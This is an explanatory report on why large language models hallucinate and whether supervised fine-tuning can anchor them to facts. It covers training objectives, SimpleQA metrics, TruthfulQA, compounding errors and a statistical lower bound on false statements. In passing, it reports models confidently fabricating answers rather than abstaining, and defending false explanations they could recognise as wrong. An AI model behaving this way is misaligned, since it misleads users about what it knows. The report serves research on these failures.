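# Hallucination in large language models and whether supervised fine-tuning can tie them to known truths

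## What hallucination is, how models are trained and how errors are counted

A large language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, after learning from a very large body of writing which pieces tend to follow which. People use these models to look things up, draft and summarise, but the models sometimes produce false statements in the same fluent, confident prose as true ones. These false statements are usually called hallucinations. In November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three widely used models what the letters PGGB stand for (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, 2026). ChatGPT gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Claude named a fund on the New York Stock Exchange, the "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", whose initials do not match. DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard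 Group Buy". All three answers are wrong, and none of the models said it did not know or asked for context.

An obvious remedy for hallucination is to train the model further on questions paired with correct answers, a step developers call supervised fine-tuning. Judging whether it works requires a definition of hallucination, and researchers use several.

### False about the world, or false to a document

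OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines a hallucination in the broad, everyday sense, as a plausible but false statement about the world generated by a language model. Researchers first used the word more narrowly, according to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) by Liu, Gangal and colleagues. In machine translation and summarisation, where the model works from a supplied text, a hallucination was output that the text did not support, even if it happened to be true. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) calls output faithful if it is consistent with the source and factual if it agrees with world knowledge.

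*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) gives examples of both failures. In one, a model contradicts the world by crediting Thomas Edison with the first practical telephone. In the other, a model receives a paragraph placing the source of the Nile in the Great Lakes region of central Africa, but its summary says "the mountain ranges of central Africa". The two standards can also conflict. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars. If a user asks where the Games took place according to the document, "Paris" is the wrong answer even though the Games were held there.

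A claim that some method cuts hallucinations by 40% is hard to interpret without knowing what the evaluators compared the answers with. In Liu and colleagues' formal scheme, an evaluator must fix a reference world $W$ (a document, a database, the public record), decide which part of it the model can see, and adopt a policy $P$ for cases where sources conflict. Each claim $c$ in the model's output for an input $x$ then has a truth value $T_{W,P}(x,c)$, which is true, false or unknown. The output counts as a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false. For example, if the question is who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature and no document is supplied, the reference world is the official record. The winner was Jon Fosse, so the answer "Haruki Murakami" is a hallucination even if the reply describes Murakami's novels correctly. Because one false claim is enough, scoring whole responses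 this way tends to penalize long answers more than short ones.

Bang and colleagues argue for a narrower definition, under which a model hallucinates when its output is inconsistent with its training data or with the input. They treat factual error as a separate problem. In their example, a model whose training data end in September 2023 says that the latest Summer Olympics were the Tokyo Games of 2021. By late 2024 that answer is out of date, but they don't count it as a hallucination because it agrees with the training data. The advantage of this definition is that nobody has to decide what is true. In practice, outsiders can seldom inspect the training data, so Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a stand-in, assuming that most advanced models have trained on it. A larger problem is that a model that repeats a falsehood from its training data doesn't count as hallucinating. The broad definition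 is therefore better for studying whether training can tie a model to what is true.

### From raw text to a chat model

Models read and write tokens, which are words or parts of words. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, the model learns to predict each token of a text from the tokens before it. It assigns a probability to a whole text by multiplying these predictions together:

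$$\hat p(w_1 w_2 \dots w_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\hat p(w_i\mid w_1\dots w_{i-1})$$

Here $w_i$ is the token in position $i$, and $\hat p(w_i\mid w_1\dots w_{i-1})$ is the probability that the model gives it in view of everything earlier in the text. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so as to lower a quantity called the cross-entropy loss. In the notation of Kalai and colleagues it is

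$$\mathcal L(\hat p)=\mathbb E_{x\sim p}\left[-\log \hat p(x)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a text, $p$ is the distribution of texts from which the training data come, and $\mathbb E_{x\sim p}$ is the average over texts drawn from $p$. The term $-\log \hat p(x)$ grows as the probability the model gives the text falls. The logarithm turns the product above into a sum, so each token adds its own term to the loss. With natural logarithms, a token to which the model gave probability 0.9 adds about 0.1, and a token to which it gave 0.01 adds about 4.6.

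This stage produces a base model, which has picked up grammar and many facts by predicting text. Researchers call these facts its parametric knowledge because they are stored in the weights (the parameters) and need no lookup. But a base model is built to continue text, so it may well follow a question with more questions, as an exam paper would.

Supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, deals with this. Developers collect prompts together with the responses they would like to see, and train further on the pairs. Write $c$ for a prompt, $r$ for the desired response and $q$ for the chosen collection, and the loss becomes

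$$\mathcal L_{\text{SFT}}(\hat p)=\mathbb E_{(c,r)\sim q}\left[-\log \hat p(r\mid c)\right]$$

SFT uses the same loss, but the texts come from $q$ instead of $p$, and the loss usually covers only the response tokens. The model still learns by raising the probability of the tokens it is trained on.

Suppose a trainer writes that Jon Fosse won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature. Fine-tuning makes those tokens more probable after that question. If the trainer had written "Haruki Murakami", the same procedure would have made that answer more probable instead, because the formula has no term for truth. Any truth in the process comes from the people who chose the examples. Training also treats the response "I don't know" as another string to imitate, whether or not the model holds the answer.

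Preference training brings in a different signal. Annotators look at two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers either adjust the model directly on these choices or, in the version that Huang and colleagues describe, first train a separate reward model to predict them and then adjust the language model until its responses earn high rewards. That last step is a form of reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own responses and the training procedure strengthens or weakens them according to a score. Leaving out the refinements, the aim is to maximise

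$$J(\hat p)=\mathbb E_{c\sim\mu,\;r\sim\hat p(\cdot\mid c)}\left[R(c,r)\right]$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution of prompts and $R(c,r)$ is the score for response $r$ to prompt $c$. The response now comes from $\hat p$, the model itself, and no longer from a file of good examples. The score need not come from human taste either: it can come from an automatic check of the answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes reinforcement learning as the method by which the company's reasoning models learn to write out a long chain of thought before they answer.

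For hallucination, the relevant difference is that reinforcement learning can penalize a false answer the model gave, while SFT on correct answers only supplies good examples. Whoever designs the score decides whether it also favors an honest "I don't know" over a lucky guess, and many scores do not.

### Three things that anchoring could mean

The question is whether further training a pretrained model on correct answers, with the objective unchanged, can give it factual anchoring. "Factual anchoring" can refer to at least three different achievements, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

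One is reliable recall, where the model has learned a fact and states it correctly however the question comes up. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, put the same factual questions to 16 models in isolation and as parts of longer queries, 600 queries in all. They found systematic mismatches. For example, a model may give Einstein's date of birth when asked only for that but fail to give it in an account of his life. Accuracy also depended on a question's position in the longer query, and right or wrong answers tended to come in runs. A single correct reply is therefore weak evidence that a model can recall a fact reliably.

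Anchoring can also mean abstention, where the model declines to answer or hedges when it lacks a fact. This requires the model to judge how reliable its knowledge is, which is a different skill from knowing more. In OpenAI's example, a small model that knows no Māori can simply say it doesn't know the answer to a question in Māori, while a model that knows some Māori has to judge how far to rely on it.

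The most demanding sense of learning a fact is integration, which means that the model can do more with the fact than recite the training sentence. Suppose fine-tuning teaches a model that a company has moved its head office from Lyon to Turin. If the model has integrated this fact, it should also place the head office in Italy, name the company when a user asks which firms have their head office in Turin, and stop giving Lyon as the current address.

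### Counting errors on SimpleQA

Much of the evidence on recall and abstention comes from tests with short answers. This report refers most often to SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in October 2024 (OpenAI, *Introducing SimpleQA*, 2024). *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) explains how OpenAI built the test's 4,326 questions. Hired trainers wrote questions with a single, stable answer, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. A second trainer answered each question independently, and OpenAI kept the question only if the two answers agreed. A grading model marks every response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, a response that names the right footballer but adds a hedged guess at a wrong one counts as incorrect.

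SimpleQA is hard by design, so its error rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. The trainers kept a question only if at least one of four responses from OpenAI's own models was wrong. Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of the questions are faulty. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) also found a good deal of repetition, including 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities, and cut the set to 1,000 questions.

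OpenAI's page on hallucination compares o4-mini with gpt-5-thinking-mini, a small model in the GPT-5 family that succeeded it, on SimpleQA without web search. Both models date from 2025 and are of historical interest now, but the comparison is unusually clear. The first three rows of the table are OpenAI's figures, and the last two are calculated from them.

| Measure | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
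|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: right answers, out of all questions | 24% | 22% |
| Error rate: wrong answers, out of all questions | 75% | 26% |
| Abstention rate: no answer, out of all questions | 1% | 52% |
| Wrong answers, out of questions not answered correctly | 99% | 33% |
| Right answers, out of questions attempted | 24% | 46% |

The o4-mini model is slightly more accurate, but gpt-5-thinking-mini does much better when we count only the questions each model failed to answer correctly and measure the share it got wrong rather than abstained on. Of all questions, o4-mini answered 75% wrongly and abstained on 1%, so its share is 75/76, or 99%. For gpt-5-thinking-mini, which answered 26% wrongly and abstained on 52%, the share is 26/78, or 33%.

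A small penalty for wrong answers is enough to put gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead of o4-mini. Wei and colleagues suggest a score that gives one point for a right answer, zero for an abstention and minus $p$ for a wrong answer. Per hundred questions, o4-mini then scores $24-75p$ and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores $22-26p$, so o4-mini leads only if $p$ is below $2/49$, or about 0.04. At $p=1$ they score −51 and −4, both lower than the zero a model would get by never answering.

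Part of the accuracy gap comes from a difference in willingness to guess. Kalai and colleagues reran the comparison, and o4-mini again did better, with 20.6% right against GPT-5-mini's 16.0%. They then added an instruction that only correct answers would earn credit and that abstaining would earn nothing. GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining and moved ahead, with 21.8% right against 20.2%. Its abstentions fell by about 62 percentage points, while its right answers rose by less than six. If its other answers stayed much the same, it would have got more than nine in ten of the questions it had been declining wrong.

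Published figures called "hallucination rates" have different denominators. The GPT-5 system card uses the term for wrong answers as a share of all SimpleQA questions, which gives gpt-5-thinking-mini a rate of 26%. Elsewhere, the card uses it for the percentage of factual claims in ChatGPT's responses that contain an error. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, divides wrong answers by all responses that were not fully correct, including partial answers. By that formula, gpt-5-thinking-mini's rate on SimpleQA is 33%. "Error rate" is the clearer name for wrong answers as a share of all questions, which leaves "hallucination rate" for wrong answers as a share of responses that were not fully correct.

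A low hallucination rate in this sense does not prove that a model is good. According to the system card, the full-size gpt-5-thinking answered 55% of SimpleQA correctly and 40% wrongly. Its hallucination rate is therefore 40/45, or 89%, far worse than gpt-5-thinking-mini's 33%. Yet it answered two and a half times as many questions correctly, and 58% of the answers it attempted were right, against 46% for mini. The smallest model in the family, gpt-5-thinking-nano, answered 11% correctly and 31% wrongly. Its hallucination rate of 35% is nearly as good as mini's, though it got only half as many questions right. Accuracy tracks how much a model recalls and the hallucination rate tracks how often it abstains, so a model can do well on one and poorly on the other. Neither number measures integration, because SimpleQA does not test the consequences of a newly taught fact.

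## Why predicting text is not the same as aiming at truth

People often explain wrong answers like those on SimpleQA by saying that next-token prediction rewards likely text, and likely text is not always true. This explanation conflates three arguments: that the training loss does not measure truth, that small errors compound as a model writes, and that a model trained on ready-made text can fail to learn the decisive step of an answer. The three have different counterarguments and different implications for fine-tuning.

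### A loss that copies the proportions in its data

Suppose a body of training text contains many sentences about whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. Of these, 70% correctly state that it doesn't and 30% repeat the misconception. Let $q$ be the probability that the model gives the correct version. Ignoring differences of wording, the average loss is

$$L(q)=-0.7\ln q-0.3\ln(1-q)$$

The derivative of the loss, $-0.7/q+0.3/(1-q)$, is zero at $q=0.7$. The loss-minimising model therefore repeats the misconception 30% of the time when it samples from its probabilities. Its loss is about 0.61. A more truthful model with $q=0.99$ would have a loss of about 1.39, because the misconception still appears in 30% of the sentences and the model gives it a probability of only 0.01. Further training on the same text would push $q$ back towards 0.7.

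Developers can instead have the model always output its most probable answer, which would make it right every time in this example. But if the proportions were reversed, it would be wrong every time, because this setting follows the majority whether or not the majority is right.

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, call a false answer that is likely under the training distribution an imitative falsehood. They contrast it with a plain failure to learn, as when they asked OpenAI's GPT-3 for 1241 × 123 and it gave 14812 instead of 152,643. Better text prediction should remove errors of that sort but make imitative falsehoods more common, because a better predictor reproduces popular misconceptions more exactly.

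To test this, Lin and colleagues wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a superstition, a myth or misinformation. The best model, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for a human participant with internet access. They counted "No comment" as truthful, so the 58% overstates how often the model gave a correct answer. Only 21% of its answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the participant's.

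Larger models generally did worse. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model answered that you get seven years of bad luck, while the next largest answered that the mirror would shatter into a million pieces.

GPT-3 scored low partly because Lin and colleagues had discarded draft questions that it consistently got right. The GPT-Neo/J result is better evidence because they didn't filter the questions using those models. They also changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, and larger models did better on these versions, so the phrasing of the questions was probably not the main problem.

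All of these models are now of historical interest, and the benchmark is dated too. Bang and colleagues point to wrong or outdated reference answers, and *Judging by the Cover* (2026) aims to remove surface features that give away the right answer in truthfulness benchmarks. The 2021 results still clearly show that predicting text can lead a model to repeat a popular misconception.

### Parrots, encyclopedias and bullshit

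Philosophers and linguists have argued more broadly that language models produce text without regard to truth. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) starts from the premise that a language pairs forms with meanings, while a language model's training data contain only the forms. Readers supply the meaning because they are used to fluent text coming from someone who means something by it. The paper therefore uses the name "stochastic parrot" for a system that strings words together by how they combined in its training data, without reference to what they mean.

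Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, gives two examples of prompts. A model completes "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong", and it completes a prompt about where Frodo Baggins went after the ring was destroyed with "the Shire". The first answer is a fact about the world and the second is a fact about a novel, but the bare model does the same task in both cases, which is to find the words likely to come next. Shanahan extends the point to fine-tuning, which he says produces a slightly skewed version of the same distribution of words, though he accepts that the skew can improve factual accuracy and reduce fabrication.

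Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued in 2024 that ChatGPT's output is bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. In a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Frankfurt distinguishes liars, who misrepresent the facts or their beliefs about them, from bullshitters, who misrepresent what they are up to. Hicks and his co-authors also define a weaker kind, "soft bullshit", which requires indifference to truth but no intention to mislead, and they hold that ChatGPT produces at least this. *When the Wrong AI Gets Called "Bullshit"* presents the objection that Frankfurt was describing agents who can care about truth or fail to, and that a language model is not such an agent.

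We can't infer much from this about how often a model will be wrong. An encyclopedia has no beliefs or concern for truth either, but it can be very accurate because its editors care about truth. Shanahan is willing to say that a model stores knowledge in the way an encyclopedia does. In a later note, *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) rejects the reading that a chatbot is "just" a next-token predictor and so cannot have beliefs. His concern was when the word "belief" is appropriate, and he thinks it becomes more appropriate as developers add images, web retrieval and robot bodies. Fine-tuning could make a model more accurate whether or not the word applies.

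### Learning which sources are reliable

The best reply to the indifference argument is that predicting text well can require representing what the text is about. For example, the most likely total on a shop receipt is the sum of the prices, so a model that can add will predict receipts better than one that can't. Shanahan considers this reply and grants that training may produce unexpected internal mechanisms. But he argues that these mechanisms can't be sensitive to truth, because the bare model has nothing outside the text to check its words against.

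Text often carries clues to its own reliability, so that claim seems too strong. In the knuckles example, suppose that half the sentences come from medical sites, where 95% are correct, and half from forums, where 45% are. Overall, 70% are still correct. A model that ignores the source has a loss of 0.61, as before. A model that recognises the source and matches the proportions in each has a loss of about 0.44. The formula still has no term for truth, but a model can now lower its loss by distinguishing reliable writers from unreliable ones.

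*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a model can group reliable sources across subjects into a "truthful persona", because they share features such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts. If so, fine-tuning on a few true answers might switch the model to that persona on all subjects, including those absent from the examples.

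They tested this on Alpaca, a model already fine-tuned to follow instructions. They trained it further on 80% of the TruthfulQA questions and tested it on the rest, which were factually unrelated. Learning that blood type has no influence on personality, for instance, doesn't help answer a question about climate. As controls, they used equal amounts of data from TriviaQA and MS MARCO, two collections of ordinary questions and answers.

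| Further fine-tuning | Truthful answers, automatic judge | Truthful answers, human judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 32% |
| True answers from TruthfulQA | 74% | 58% |
| False answers from TruthfulQA | 10% | 7% |
| TriviaQA | 24% | 15% |
| MS MARCO | 38% | 21% |

Fine-tuning on 20% of TruthfulQA worked as well as fine-tuning on 80%, which suggests that the examples brought out something the model had already learned. In a control experiment, training on correct answers from TriviaQA made Alpaca less truthful about misconceptions. Examples seem to help only when a truthful source and an untruthful one would give different answers.

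Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption and that "no" is often the right answer, so the jump to 74% may have come from the model learning to contradict the question. On a separate collection of misconceptions, human judges found an increase only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error. The evidence for a persona that works across all subjects is therefore weaker than it appears from the table.

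A second experiment shows that whether a model generalises truthfulness depends on its pretraining data. Joshi and colleagues trained small models from scratch on equations produced by invented "agents". Each operator symbol had a true reading, such as addition, and a false one, such as subtraction. Some agents never appeared with one of the operators during training. When the data contained a group of agents who were truthful across all operators, the model gave the true reading of the missing operator for an agent who had been truthful on the others. In another version, each agent was truthful about some operators and not others, with little overlap between agents. The model then gave the false reading even for the most truthful of the agents it was tested on. The data still contained every true answer, but no recognisable group of reliable agents connected them.

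The persona hypothesis also covers only part of the problem, because Joshi and colleagues restrict it to falsehoods that the training data support and exclude those that a model makes up. A model could imitate the most careful source on the internet and still not have learned an obscure person's birthday. Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound on errors for facts like these.

### Do errors compound?

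The computer scientist Yann LeCun is associated with a more sweeping argument, which would apply even to a model trained on nothing but true sentences. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) gives its usual form. If each token goes wrong with independent probability $e$, an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability

$$P(\text{correct})=(1-e)^n$$

With $e=0.01$ and $n=500$, this is about 0.7%. To get 500-token answers right 90% of the time, a model could make an error in only about one token in 4,700.

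The arithmetic is correct, but the formula treats every token as equally risky. Most tokens in an answer are grammar, filler or one of several acceptable wordings. If only ten of the 500 could make the answer false, the same 1% risk on each would leave it correct about 90% of the time. *Beyond Exponential Decay* makes a related proposal to separate tokens by how much they depend on distant parts of the text.

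A model's errors are also not independent, which sometimes makes matters worse. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, built three sets of questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then a false explanation for it. ChatGPT could identify 67% of its own mistakes, and GPT-4 could identify 87%. Suppose a user asks whether 1,009 is prime, which it is. A model that begins with "No" may then offer 17 × 59 as the factorization. That product is 1,003, and the model might well reject the factorization if asked about it separately. Zhang and colleagues use the term snowballing for an early mistake that leads to others the model would not otherwise make.

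*Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) reports a similar effect in arithmetic. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the factors, so mistakes in the product's earlier digits should not affect it. But models predicted the last digit better when the earlier digits in their context were correct. The paper suggests that a model whose output contains mistakes may continue to make them, as though that were the task.

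*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) measured how strongly consecutive claims in long answers depend on each other. An unsupported claim was 1.28 to 2.85 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one, and the ratio rose with model size. Some of this is because models know certain topics badly. When the comparison included only answers with both supported and unsupported claims, the ratio fell to between 1.08 and 1.71 but stayed above 1. The paper tested small Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, so the trend with size may not extend to the largest systems.

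When errors cluster in this way, LeCun's formula underestimates how many answers are entirely correct. Suppose a claim is false 10% of the time after a true one and 28.5% of the time after a false one, a ratio of 2.85. In the long run, about 12% of claims are false. If these errors were independent, a ten-claim answer would be entirely correct about 27% of the time. With clustering, the figure is about 34%, because the errors are concentrated in fewer answers. The formula also does not measure how bad the remaining answers are.

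Assuming that errors are independent can also be too optimistic. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) gave models repetitive tasks with a single correct output, and found that errors accumulated faster than independence predicts once the output passed a certain length, typically between about 10 and 300. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) suggests a simple way this might happen. If every step has the same basic error rate $\bar q$ and each past error raises the later rates in proportion to a coefficient $c$, the error rate at step $t$ is roughly $\bar q(1+c)^{t-1}$. If $\bar q$ and $c$ were both 1%, the error rate would reach 2.7% by step 101. The paper does not fit either number to data, so this is only an intuition.

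The argument depends mostly on the assumption that a model never recovers from an error. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) still asserts that a model cannot itself roll back an early error. The wrong tokens do stay in the text, but a reasoning model can check a wrong step, note the mistake and try again, so that its final answer is based on the second attempt.

Even modest powers of recovery change the result completely. Let $p_t$ be the probability that the work is on track after $t$ tokens, and suppose that a model which has gone wrong gets back on track with probability $r$ at each token. Then

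$$p_{t+1}=(1-e)\,p_t+r\,(1-p_t)$$

and $p_t$ settles at $r/(r+e)$ instead of falling to zero. With $e=0.01$ and $r=0.05$, it settles at about 83%, however long the answer. These numbers are invented, but real behaviour is plainly closer to this than to LeCun's formula. At a risk of irreparable error of only 0.1% per token, a chain of thought of 10,000 tokens would succeed about once in 22,000 attempts, and reasoning models do far better than that on long problems. *Beyond Exponential Decay* also cites evidence, from the writer Gwern in 2023, of error rates that fall at certain points in a sequence. Recovery is not automatic, though. In the snowballing experiments, the models carried on defending answers whose faults they could recognise.

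### When the training text gives the next step away

LeCun assumes that the model has learned to predict the next token accurately and goes wrong only when it generates text. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, argue that for some tasks the model never learns to do this. They blame teacher forcing, the usual way of training on text, in which the model predicts each token from the correct tokens before it, even if it would have written different ones.

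A model is given a map on which five roads leave a town, each passing through a string of villages, and has to list the villages on the only road that reaches the destination. The first village is the hardest to predict, because the model has to look ahead to see where each road ends. In training, however, the model is given the correct earlier villages when it predicts each later one, so it can get the later ones right just by following the road it is already on. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) explains how this shortcut, which Bachmann and Nagarajan call the "Clever Hans cheat", interferes with learning the first step. Once the model can predict the later tokens this way, too little training signal remains to teach it the planning that the first token needs. When it has to write the route itself, it picks a road more or less at random and usually ends up in the wrong place, even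 though it follows that road correctly.

Bachmann and Nagarajan found that the Transformer and Mamba architectures both failed on a minimal planning task of this type, although the task is easy to learn. They also report preliminary evidence that training a model to predict several tokens ahead resolves the failure.

The best reply to this argument is that it covers only certain classes of task, and recalling a fact isn't obviously one of them. If the right response is the single word "Turin", the model has no earlier answer tokens to use. The argument is stronger when a training response gives a verdict and then justifies it, because the justification may be easy to predict from the verdict, while reaching the verdict takes work that the training text doesn't show. Trainers could reduce the problem by putting the reasoning first.

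Supervised fine-tuning can change the data that leads models to imitate falsehoods, since trainers can replace a 70/30 mixture with answers that are all correct. But it keeps the same objective, which still doesn't account for truth and still relies on given prefixes. Compounding errors arise during decoding, when the finished model writes its answer token by token, so they relate to fine-tuning only indirectly.

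## The statistical lower bound on false statements after pretraining

OpenAI's 2025 preprint on hallucination opens with an example in which the researchers asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of one of them, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, argue that good text prediction produces errors such as a wrong birthday for Kalai even when the training text contains no falsehoods. Imitation, compounding errors and shortcuts in training don't explain such errors well. There is no popular misconception about Kalai's birthday to imitate, and a date is too short for errors to build up. Their example is a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday. A phone keyboard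 that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is working as it should, but a program that makes up whole sentences of this type will nearly always write something false, because far more such sentences are false than true.

Kalai and Vempala proved a lower bound on how often a pretrained model makes false statements when it generates text without a prompt. With Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang, they extended the bound to questions and to answers such as "I don't know", first in the preprint and then in the 2026 *Nature* paper.

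### Using a language model to judge validity

Kalai and colleagues start from the idea that a model can reliably write valid statements only if its probabilities separate them from errors. They split a finite set of plausible texts into valid texts $\mathcal V$ and errors $\mathcal E$. As before, $p$ is the distribution of the training text and $\hat p$ is the model. The training text contains no errors, so $p(\mathcal E)=0$. The model's error rate is $\text{err}=\hat p(\mathcal E)$, the probability that a text it generates is an error.

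We can build a quiz by tossing a fair coin for each item. On heads, we draw a statement from $p$, which produces only valid statements. On tails, we pick one of the errors uniformly at random. A valid statement $x$ then comes up with probability $p(x)/2$, and each error with probability $1/(2|\mathcal E|)$, where $|\mathcal E|$ is the number of errors. The task is to decide whether each item is valid.

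Nobody has trained the language model for this task, but its probabilities can supply the verdicts. If $\hat p(x)>1/|\mathcal E|$, count $x$ as valid, and otherwise count it as an error. Let $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ (for "is it valid") be the probability that this rule misjudges an item. Theorem 1 then holds for any model $\hat p$:

$$\text{err}\;\ge\;2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}-\frac{|\mathcal V|}{|\mathcal E|}-\delta,\qquad \delta=\left|\hat p(\mathcal T)-p(\mathcal T)\right|$$

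Here $|\mathcal V|$ is the number of valid texts, and $\mathcal T$ is the set of texts whose $\hat p(x)$ exceeds the threshold $1/|\mathcal E|$. The term $\delta$ measures one kind of miscalibration, the gap between how often the model writes texts from $\mathcal T$ and how often such texts occur in the training distribution.

Suppose the only texts are 365 statements about one person's birthday, one for each date, and the model has learned nothing about which is true. The model gives each statement a probability of 1/365, which is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the rule rejects them all. Its only error is rejecting the true statement, which makes up half the quiz, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}=1/2$. No text is above the threshold, so $\delta=0$. The theorem's lower bound on the error rate is therefore $1-1/364$, or 99.725%, and the actual rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

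The proof treats texts above and below the threshold separately. Each error above the threshold appears in the quiz with probability $1/(2|\mathcal E|)$, but the model generates it with probability greater than $1/|\mathcal E|$. These errors therefore add at least twice as much to $\text{err}$ as to $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$.

Below the threshold, the rule's mistakes are the valid statements it rejected. If $\mathcal B$ is the set of all texts at or below the threshold, these mistakes make up $p(\mathcal B)/2$ of the quiz, and twice that is $p(\mathcal B)$. The model writes texts from $\mathcal B$ with probability at least $p(\mathcal B)-\delta$. Valid texts account for at most $|\mathcal V|/|\mathcal E|$ of this probability, because $\mathcal B$ contains at most $|\mathcal V|$ of them and the model gives each a probability of at most $1/|\mathcal E|$. The model therefore writes errors from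 $\mathcal B$ with probability at least $p(\mathcal B)-\delta-|\mathcal V|/|\mathcal E|$. Adding the bounds for texts above and below the threshold gives the theorem.

The proof doesn't assume that a language model writes one token at a time, so it also applies to a program that produces whole documents at once. A second version of the bound covers prompts, replacing $|\mathcal V|/|\mathcal E|$ with the largest number of valid responses to any prompt divided by the smallest number of wrong responses to any prompt.

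### Why cross-entropy makes δ small

If $\delta$ were usually large, the theorem would rarely tell us anything. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining pushes it towards zero. Imagine multiplying the model's probability for every text in $\mathcal T$ by a factor $s$, then rescaling all the probabilities so that they again add up to one. With natural logarithms, the cross-entropy loss becomes

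$$\mathcal L(s)=\mathcal L(1)-p(\mathcal T)\ln s+\ln\bigl(s\,\hat p(\mathcal T)+1-\hat p(\mathcal T)\bigr)$$

At $s=1$ the slope of this curve is $\hat p(\mathcal T)-p(\mathcal T)$, and its absolute value is $\delta$. If the model writes texts from $\mathcal T$ 60% of the time but they make up 70% of the training distribution, the slope is −0.1, and raising $s$ a little lowers the loss. A model at a minimum of the loss must therefore have $\delta=0$, as long as it can make this kind of adjustment.

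This is a weak form of calibration. A model that gives every text the same probability has $\delta=0$, even though it has learned nothing about the language. The argument also concerns the average loss over the whole distribution $p$. A model trained repeatedly on a small set can keep lowering its loss on that set by memorising it, while $\delta$ grows. The assumption that $\delta$ is small is therefore more plausible for pretraining on a very large body of text than for long training on a few thousand examples.

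### Facts that appear only once

Theorem 1 doesn't determine the size of $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$. For facts that follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues can bound the error rate using a count from the training data. In their model of "arbitrary facts", each prompt $c$ has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the other prompts' answers, so knowing a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help predict another person's. In the training text, a prompt is sometimes followed by its correct answer and sometimes by an abstention, and both count as valid.

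The count they need is the singleton rate. If $\mathcal S$ is the set of prompts that the training data answer exactly once, and $N$ is the total number of training examples, then

$$\text{sr}=\frac{|\mathcal S|}{N}$$

Suppose four of ten training examples give Einstein's birthday, three give Marie Curie's, and the other three each give a different private individual's. The singleton rate is 3/10.

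The idea comes from Alan Turing's estimate of "missing mass", which I. J. Good published in 1953. Turing estimated the probability that the next observation will be something new as the share of past observations that had turned up exactly once. This works because, if we remove one of the ten examples at random, the person it mentions will be missing from the other nine only if the example was a singleton, which happens 30% of the time. We can therefore expect about 30% of new birthday mentions to be about someone who does not appear in the training data.

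For arbitrary facts, with probability at least 99%, any training algorithm produces a model for which

$$\text{err}\;\ge\;\text{sr}-\delta-\frac{2}{K}-\frac{6\ln N+35}{\sqrt N}$$

where $K$ is the smallest number of wrong answers that any prompt has. For birthdays it is 364. With a singleton rate of 20%, $N=10^8$ examples and $\delta=0$, the bound is

$$0.2-\frac{2}{364}-\frac{6\ln 10^8+35}{10^4}\approx 0.2-0.0055-0.0146\approx 0.180$$

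A perfectly calibrated model would thus give a false birthday in at least 18% of its responses. The bound falls by one percentage point for every point of miscalibration $\delta$, so it is about 8% at $\delta=0.1$ and zero at $\delta=0.18$.

The bound is close to the best possible. Kalai and colleagues show that an efficient algorithm can produce a calibrated model whose error rate is at most about 20.1% in this example. The lower bound depends heavily on the size of the dataset. It falls to about 7.7% with a million examples instead of a hundred million, and with 100,000 it is negative and therefore uninformative.

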